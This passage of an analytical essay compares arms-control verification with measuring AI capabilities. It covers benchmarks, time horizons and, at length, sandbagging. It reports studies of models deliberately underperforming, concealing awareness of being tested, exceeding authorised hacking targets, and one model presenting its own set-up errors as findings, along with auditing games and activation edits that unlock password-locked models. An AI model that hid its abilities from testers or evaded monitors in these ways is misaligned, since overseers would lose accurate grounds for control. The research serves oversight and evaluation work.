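In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2017) argues that the fear of losing weapons on the ground encourages governments to launch them on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from the sea off Norway could reach Moscow in about ten. In 1983 sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm of American missiles in the Soviet warning system, and in 1995 the Russians mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a submarine-launched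 missile.

Von Hippel also retells a story from Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, about the satellite pictures that calmed American fears of a missile gap. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Kennedy administration let Moscow know that the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles. In Ellsberg's account, this alarmed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and drove him to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year. Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had, but now he learned that the Americans knew too and that he could no longer bluff. He had other reasons for the deployment, including defending Cuba, so the pictures explain only part of it.

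### Why governments turn inspectors away

A state that intends to keep its promises may still have good reason to refuse observation if it could help an attacker. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a theory of arms control based on this problem.

In their model, one state could secretly build new weapons while another watches. Each attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes obvious to everyone. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ, which measures how good the monitoring is. The overall chance of exposure is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). A cheat who is exposed loses the rewards of the deal, worth at most S. Leaving aside the discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

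[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where G is what the cheat gains by having the new weapons instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right-hand side comes to 5, so monitoring must detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts.

But inspectors good enough to do that might also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Suppose the monitored state in this example can't safely allow a detection rate above 30 percent, because above that rate its rival would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The two states then can't reach a deal, even though both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, some deal is always possible without this trade-off, because the monitored state could accept more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

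Between the world wars, the British government opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low they were, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to observe. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory, and the 1987 treaty provided for less access.

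The arms races in the study's three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases make it hard to treat a refusal as proof of cheating, though they don't prove that the trade-off caused every failure. Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the problem also gets worse as arsenals get smaller. A country with five bases has more to lose from revealing one than a country with fifty.

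### Israel, Iraq and the Soviet biologists

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Its official position is that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Few people doubt that they exist, especially since 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of its interior to a British newspaper. Outside estimates of the number of warheads vary widely, but about 90 is a common figure.

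Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 despite widespread suspicion that it had the bomb, but they were fighting to regain territory they had lost six years earlier. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025. These attacks are consistent with an Israeli arsenal that deters little besides attempts to destroy the country, although Israel's conventional strength and its American ally could also explain its opponents' restraint. Either way, those opponents only had to believe that Israel had some nuclear weapons. They did not need a count, because none of them could hope to destroy the arsenal in a first strike and so they had no reason to calculate how many weapons would survive.

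Iraq had the opposite problem, because other governments believed in weapons that no longer existed. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it was hiding something. The usual explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

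Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, relying on a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. They argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of letting the inspectors in.

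Saddam's own account gives the older view some support. In 2004, as a prisoner, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out. But wanting to hide a weakness is not quite the same as pretending to have a weapon, and the prewar recordings are better evidence than his later recollection.

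Washington could not tell a disarmed Iraq from one that was hiding its weapons well. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq's weapons programmes continued. Since Iraq had a history of skilful concealment, they were not surprised to find little direct evidence. Analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles in 1960, until satellites showed how few there were. In Iraq, the agencies discovered their mistake only after the invasion. An evaluator who suspects an AI system of hiding its abilities could make the same mistake by treating a poor test result as evidence of concealment.

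The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for over a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed inside account of the programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

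*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difficulty of controlling weapons like these to how hard it is for an outsider to distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and to how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread. Modern biotechnology has both problems, so the paper places it in a "dead zone" for arms control, along with drones and cyber weapons.

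Long-range missiles moved to the easy end of this scale over time. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as military ones. By 1971 the missiles had moved into silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the first missile agreements possible, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the changes in the rockets. Both probably helped, though the changes in the rockets were partly luck.

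An AI system has more in common with the Soviet biological programme than with a missile. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a data centre can run a company's accounts or a cyberattack. The building looks much the same from outside whatever its use. The number of vials or model files would also be a poor measure of the danger, because a small bacterial culture can grow into a large stock and anyone with enough hardware can copy a model's weights.

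The resemblance has limits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the large computer clusters that train AI models between missile silos and fermenters, because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated chip industry. They are at least easier to find than a laboratory. But thousands of people knew about the Soviet programme, and one of them could defect. If an AI system has an ability that tests have not brought out, there may be no insider who knows about it.

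While the Soviet programme stayed secret, it could not deter anyone.

### Deterrence before satellites

The missile gap came at the end of a longer period of uncertainty. For eleven years after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, neither superpower had a reliable count of the other's forces, and neither attacked the other.

In those years the US government knew more about Soviet forces than many of its own experts thought. Long and Green describe Project Wringer, in which interviewers questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. The maps and descriptions these people provided helped the Air Force choose targets. By 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall had access to such intelligence and knew that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load their weapons. Most of his RAND colleagues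 assumed that the Soviet bases were secret and well protected, and that the American ones were dangerously exposed.

Fear of surprise attack shaped how the United States ran its forces. By 1960 about a third of its bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, and for much of the following decade some flew around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard. In January 1961 one bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. William Perry, a later defence secretary whom von Hippel quotes, came to believe that the real threat had been the two sides blundering into war, not a deliberate Soviet surprise attack. If he was right, deterrence held without a count of the other side's forces, but the precautions that people took because they lacked one created new dangers.

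In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, hoping to reduce the danger of surprise attack. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. He had a sound military reason to refuse, because photographs of Soviet air bases would have shown American planners how easily they could destroy his bombers. In 1958 ten governments met in Geneva to discuss preventing surprise attack, but they reached no agreement.

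### What is left of the first premise

Nuclear deterrence did not depend on each side having an accurate picture of the other. It worked for years without that knowledge, and Israel's opponents have never had it. But where rivals were strong enough to consider disarming each other, a count of the other side's weapons gave them a useful upper limit on what it could do. McNamara needed that limit to work out that enough American weapons would survive a Soviet attack, and he also needed Moscow not to know where the American submarines were.

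The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Applied to AI, it means that humans would need good grounds for believing that a hostile system could not disable every means they had of stopping it, but they would not need to know exactly how capable it was. They would also be safer if they could hide some of those means from the system, as both superpowers tried to hide their submarines from each other.

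## Why tests show the least an AI can do, not the most

Arms control negotiators could use flight tests to set an upper limit on the number of warheads on a missile, because a country would be unlikely to rely on a load it had never flown. AI developers also learn what a model can do mainly by testing it, but their results don't set an upper limit in the same way, because even a model that always tries its best can do something for the first time outside any test. The limit would be even harder to find if a model deliberately held back.

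### What a failed test leaves open

If a model breaks into a practice server when a tester asks it to, it has the skill, at least for servers like that one. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have written unclear instructions, left out a program that any real attacker would have, or stopped the run too early. Elicitation means removing such obstacles, through better prompts, better tools or further training, to bring out a model's full performance. Nobody can be sure that elicitation is complete, since someone may think of a better tool next month. A test score therefore shows the least the model can do, a lower bound on its capability, but a defender who wants to know whether a shutdown system would survive an attack needs an upper bound.

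A poorly set-up test can easily make an AI model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models samples of its employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on how much text those models could process and produce so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

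Careful testers look for this kind of mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix problems unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check afterwards whether its budget was big enough. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

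Repeated trials can make bad luck an unlikely explanation for a model's failure, but they can't rule out poor elicitation. If a model fails 60 independent attempts at some kind of task, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 5 percent, because a model with a 5 percent success rate would fail all 60 attempts only about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). But that bound applies only to the prompts, tools and budget used in the test, and the same model might succeed half the time with a better tool.

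Even a low success rate can be dangerous if failure has no consequences for the attacker. A system with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Defenders who notice the early failures can step in, so the number of attempts an attacker gets may matter more than the success rate.

Some successes also overstate what a model can do. A model may exploit a loophole in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR has several people review suspicious-looking runs. Developers may also have trained the model on very similar problems. In that case, a high score on a hacking benchmark is good evidence that the model can solve similar problems, but weaker evidence that it can hack a company.

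### How METR's time horizon works

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solves, which is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed expressing a model's ability in human working time instead. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

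METR starts by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, and for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

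where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that would take a person one hour, a 20 percent chance at 16 hours, and about a 9 percent chance at 40 hours. The curve has no cut-off at four hours, though people sometimes read a four-hour horizon as the longest job a model can manage.

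Success also varies a good deal between tasks of the same length, which the fitted curve does not show. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A defender would want to know which tasks it always succeeded at.

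Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper reported, in a piece for METR on the measure's limits, that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models saw the screen poorly. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at around two minutes. Anyone using the horizon to judge a possible attack would have to ask which of these kinds of work the attack required.

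The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for this. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A defender needs to know both how fast AI is improving and how good a particular model is, but METR's chart is much better evidence of the first.

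### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026, METR had too few of these tasks. Most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least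 some of the time. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

A cautious planner in McNamara's position would prepare for a 66-hour horizon, the top of the interval, but could still underestimate the model, because the interval mainly reflects the small number of tasks and doesn't allow for better tools or a different kind of work. Cotra mentions AI agents that had already written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from the agents' measured horizons.

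Forecasts did not give a reliable upper limit either. In January Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she thought this guess was much too conservative.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of the abilities a model would need to speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. According to press coverage summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length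 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over the longer period from 2019, METR had found a doubling time of six to seven months.

In the same update, the models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

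Better elicitation might have produced better designs in these tests, so the failures give defenders only some comfort. Some parts of an attack also need little judgement. A model can practise breaking into computers with automatic feedback, much as it practises coding, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. Running a campaign against alert opponents for months would need more of the judgement that the models lacked.

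Some critics think the horizon overstates what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Real work is messier, and METR says that models do worse on messy tasks. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. It is less useful for setting an upper bound on what models can do, because figures from everyday use also depend on how well people prompt and equip them.

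### The same score, different abilities

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

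Each percentage is the share of the marking scheme that a model satisfied. When Hong and colleagues ran an earlier version of the test in October, the leading models scored 65 percent. The researchers warned that this did not mean AI was 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the models might have earned the easier marks. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try and Epoch had partly automated that step.

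An average can also hide a model's strengths. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering. Someone worried about cyberattacks would probably care more about the software score, so the overall ranking would lead them to watch the wrong model.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score might reflect a very large difference in ability or almost none. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even occasional success would be transformative.

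Time horizons were meant to help by measuring AI ability in hours, which everyone understands, but hours turn out to be uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. No AI score yet has a unit as even as a count of missiles, where going from 100 to 200 doubled the number of launchers whatever anyone thought of their quality.

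### When a model passes everything

A model's failure on a test can support a limited argument for safety. For example, a model that can't do the easy parts of a cyberattack probably can't carry out a whole one. That argument no longer holds once the model passes the test. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

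Anthropic faced this problem when assessing whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than earlier models. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but unlike with its earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

The tests have become less informative since then. OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in the form of unfamiliar games. A model that can only just solve the hardest problem on ExploitBench and one that could do far more would both score 100 percent. The model's successors may improve a great deal without the score changing.

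OpenAI also tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't show the most GPT-6 Astra could do to an unauthorised target, because the test measured only how often models went beyond their permitted targets.

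Harder tests restore some of the lost information, as METR's new tasks did in November. But people have to write them, and long tasks are expensive to check and to time on human experts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models would take about a year (3.3 doublings) to reach the top of a suite with tasks ten times longer than the current horizon.

### From a score to the chance of winning

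Goldstein's model of war depends on the probability that the AI would win. He argues that human rivals can estimate their odds of winning because they know a fair amount about each other's military spending, and because other armies have usually fought with the same kinds of weapon. A conflict with an AI might be over information or control of large parts of the internet, and hardly anyone has fought a war like that.

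The two sides would also differ physically. Goldstein points out that chemical and biological weapons might not harm a machine. Machines have weaknesses that people don't share, such as a constant need for electricity, so the two sides' military strength would be hard to compare in the usual ways. He adds that an AI would make decisions on a different timescale, perhaps in nanoseconds. That exaggerates the speed of today's models, which can take minutes to work through a hard problem, though thousands of copies could work at once.

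The opacity of AI models and their unpredictability in new settings are problems specific to AI. Most of Goldstein's other reasons make the war hard to predict for everyone, including the AI.

Humans may not need an upper bound on every one of an AI's abilities. Wohlstetter's retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles in a row, and an AI's attack might also depend on several steps. Suppose it had to steal login details, take over a data centre and then keep the power on for a month. If humans could be confident that it had at most a 5 percent chance of keeping the power on, they would know that the whole plan had at most a 5 percent chance of working, whatever the AI's hacking skills. That limit would cover the AI's other plans only if they needed the same power supply, and a capable system might find one that didn't. Still, showing that a plan needs electricity is probably easier than measuring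 everything an AI can do.

### Does the AI know its own strength?

The worry about one-sided knowledge assumes that the AI knows its own capabilities even when humans cannot measure them. Goldstein assumes this when he says that situationally aware systems (those that understand their own circumstances) would know their capabilities.

Current models can predict only roughly what they can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Some models, but not all, became more realistic after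 failing.

Those models are now at least a year old, but the Epoch tests suggest the problem persists. In the November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. GPT-6 Astra failed in a similar way in October, when it misread its own experiment and mistook a fault in the set-up for a limit on ability. A model that made the same mistake about itself would underestimate its own abilities.

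If an AI system is this unsure of its own abilities, the gap between what it knows about them and what humans know is smaller than assumed in the argument, which may make it easier for the two sides to agree on terms. But humans would still lack an upper bound on those abilities, and the system might turn out to be stronger than either side expected. A system that overrates its chances may also attack when a better-informed one would have been deterred.

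The AI could also learn about its own abilities faster than humans could. With enough computing power, it could copy a target's software and practise on it thousands of times, choosing its own tools and budget. It would then have much better evidence about its chances of success than its developers would, unless they were watching the computers it practised on.

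## When the AI itself conceals what it can do

If an AI model can tell that someone is testing it and has some reason to hide an ability, it can give a worse answer than its best. A missile's owners may cover its silo or encrypt the signals from a test flight, but the missile itself plays no part in the deception.

Better elicitation can raise a score that poor testing has made too low. But a model that is concealing a capability may also recognise the improved test as a test and fail it.

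Sandbagging means concealing an ability by performing below it on a test. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, trace it to two sources. Developers can instruct or train a model to do badly, usually to study sandbagging, or a model can sandbag because of goals it acquired in training. The adversary in Goldstein's argument would sandbag for its own reasons, but in nearly all the experiments, researchers trained or told the model to do it.

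An open refusal is easier to deal with because the tester can see it. OpenAI looks for refusals with probes, simple formulas that detect a property of a model from its activations (the numbers it computes while it works). According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI then counts every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper bound on the score. This correction covers only what the probes identify as a refusal, so a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake still counts as a failure.

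Commercial models have sandbagged in staged scenarios. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes cases from 2025 in which GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that Apollo Research's testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. The scenarios are therefore better evidence that GPT-5 could reason its way to sandbagging than that it had its own goals to protect.

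### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

To hide an ability only from testers, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it does not necessarily change how the model behaves. Developers mostly publish figures for how often their models mention being tested, because another AI can search the written reasoning for such remarks.

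In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model remarks less often on being tested, the decline cannot show whether it has become less aware of tests or only quieter about them. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model brought up being tested without prompting fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

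Smaller models show a similar split. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. When a test prompt was paired with one from an ordinary conversation, a probe applied to each model's best layer correctly identified which was which more than 70 percent of the time. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and such signs were hardly more common for the prompts the probe scored as most test-like. The probe may partly have detected differences between exam questions and chat rather than a belief about being tested.

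Donnelly and colleagues tested whether anyone can detect that a model knows it is being tested when the model conceals this. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the sign to label which answers involved awareness. They then tried three families of tools for reading a model's internal state, without giving the tools any information about what the sign meant. None of them reliably found the awareness. This was supposed to be an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. It added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 0.2 percent on a set of staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

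The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, pushing a model's internal state towards or away from "this is a test" altered how safely it behaved, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Other researchers added or deleted remarks about testing in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on the answers.

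One reason for the disagreement may be that experiments meant to suppress a model's awareness of being tested also weaken its refusals directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found 5,000 neurons, or individual computing units, whose activity changed when a model remarked that it was in a test. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated the remarks. It also made QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often, but the missing remarks accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of that fall. About half of it came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, which researchers could mistake for an effect of awareness.

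Most of this research is about whether models behave better when they think someone is watching. If they do, testers will misjudge the models' intentions. But a model's awareness of being watched does not by itself show that it also solves fewer problems than it could.

### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an experiment on catching sandbagging, which it had run with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which of them were concealing abilities and on which tasks (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The second team did not know how many models were concealing something or how the first team had trained them.

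Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The builders had trained each, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. A high score with the password would prove that the model still had the skill. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only in hacking exercises. The other three models did not sandbag, but the builders gave two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak.

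In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. To win, they had to be at least 90 percent confident that each concealing model was sandbagging, and no more than 50 percent confident that each honest one was. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling all five honest would have got three right.

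| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealing on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealing on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but it clearly erred in Cedar's favor, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's mistakes, and its transcripts contained no sign that it was doing so.

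The honest models appeared to be hiding what they could do. An AI assistant helping to read the transcripts noted that Baobab had scored 49.9 percent on a set of hard science questions, and took a score so close to half as a sign that the model had chosen it deliberately. Yew was a copy of a small model the investigators already knew and trusted, padded with layers that did nothing so that it appeared larger. The investigators expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its failures suspicious. American intelligence agencies had made a similar mistake over Iraq.

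Probes worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the investigators did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For a given type of task, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution from a stronger model. A single worked example teaches very little chemistry or programming, so if the model's score on the other questions then jumps, most of the improvement probably comes from ability it already had.

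Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the investigators now identified it correctly. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time before trying the method on hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak was concealing its ability. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, which made them less suspicious of it. In the end, they got two of five classifications right. When the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. In every case where a model was sandbagging, training on one correct demonstration of the right kind of task restored its full performance.

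Some honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions from a single example. The trusted small model did too, on a set of reasoning tasks, though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

### Why removal is easier than detection

Suppose an honest model and a sandbagging one both score 40 percent, and training on one example raises both to 50. An evaluator measuring the models' capabilities can record 50 for each without knowing why the first score was too low. But the evaluator still can't tell which model was sandbagging, because a clearer idea of the answer format could have produced the same gain. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing any sandbagging without first trying to prove that it is happening.

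This is somewhat encouraging for deterrence, because people could correct their estimate of an AI system's ability without deciding whether it had deceived them, much as McNamara could set aside what Moscow intended. But if they left that question open, they would miss a valuable warning, since a system that deliberately fails a test has revealed something about its goals. Its developers would want to know that before giving it control of anything important.

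The method also has a practical limit that Oak exposed. The demonstration has to show the task on which the model is holding back, so the evaluators must already suspect it of holding back there and have a correct solution. They can write one for a school chemistry problem, but they may not be able to for open-ended research, and nobody could write one for an ability that no human expert has.

Trained stand-ins like Cedar may be poor guides to a system that hides its abilities for its own reasons. Their builders trained them directly to imitate a weaker model, so they did not have to decide when to hide or how badly to perform. A system that had to work this out might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. It might also represent its deception more clearly internally, which would make it easier for the probes to detect. On the other hand, a password lock may be unusually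 easy to break, because it adds only a shallow habit and leaves the underlying skill intact. Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models trained to do so can resist some forms of training meant to bring out their abilities, although other forms quickly succeeded.

The game and an earlier trial also involved only ten models and one team of investigators. The results show that a determined builder can fool capable people, but the sample is too small to estimate how often that would happen.

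### Unlocking models from the inside

In 2026 several groups tried to recover hidden abilities without retraining, by editing a model's activations while it ran. The most successful results are in a paper from August by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They first recorded the activations of a password-locked model as it answered the same questions with the password and without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, along which the honest and the sandbagging states lie apart. They then ran the locked model and replaced its activations h, in a few chosen layers, with

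h − (h · v)v + tv

The middle term removes the model's current position along v, and the last term replaces it with t, its position when the model answers honestly. The rest of the model's state stays the same.

The lock released abruptly. In one small model, the sandbagging position was −28 and the honest position was +68. Moving gradually from the first to the second changed accuracy little until about 60 percent of the way, where accuracy rose steeply. Setting the position to zero would have covered less than a third of the distance, which helps to explain why earlier, cruder edits often failed.

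The researchers measured success as the share of the hidden performance that came back:

recovery = (score after the edit − locked score) / (honest score − locked score)

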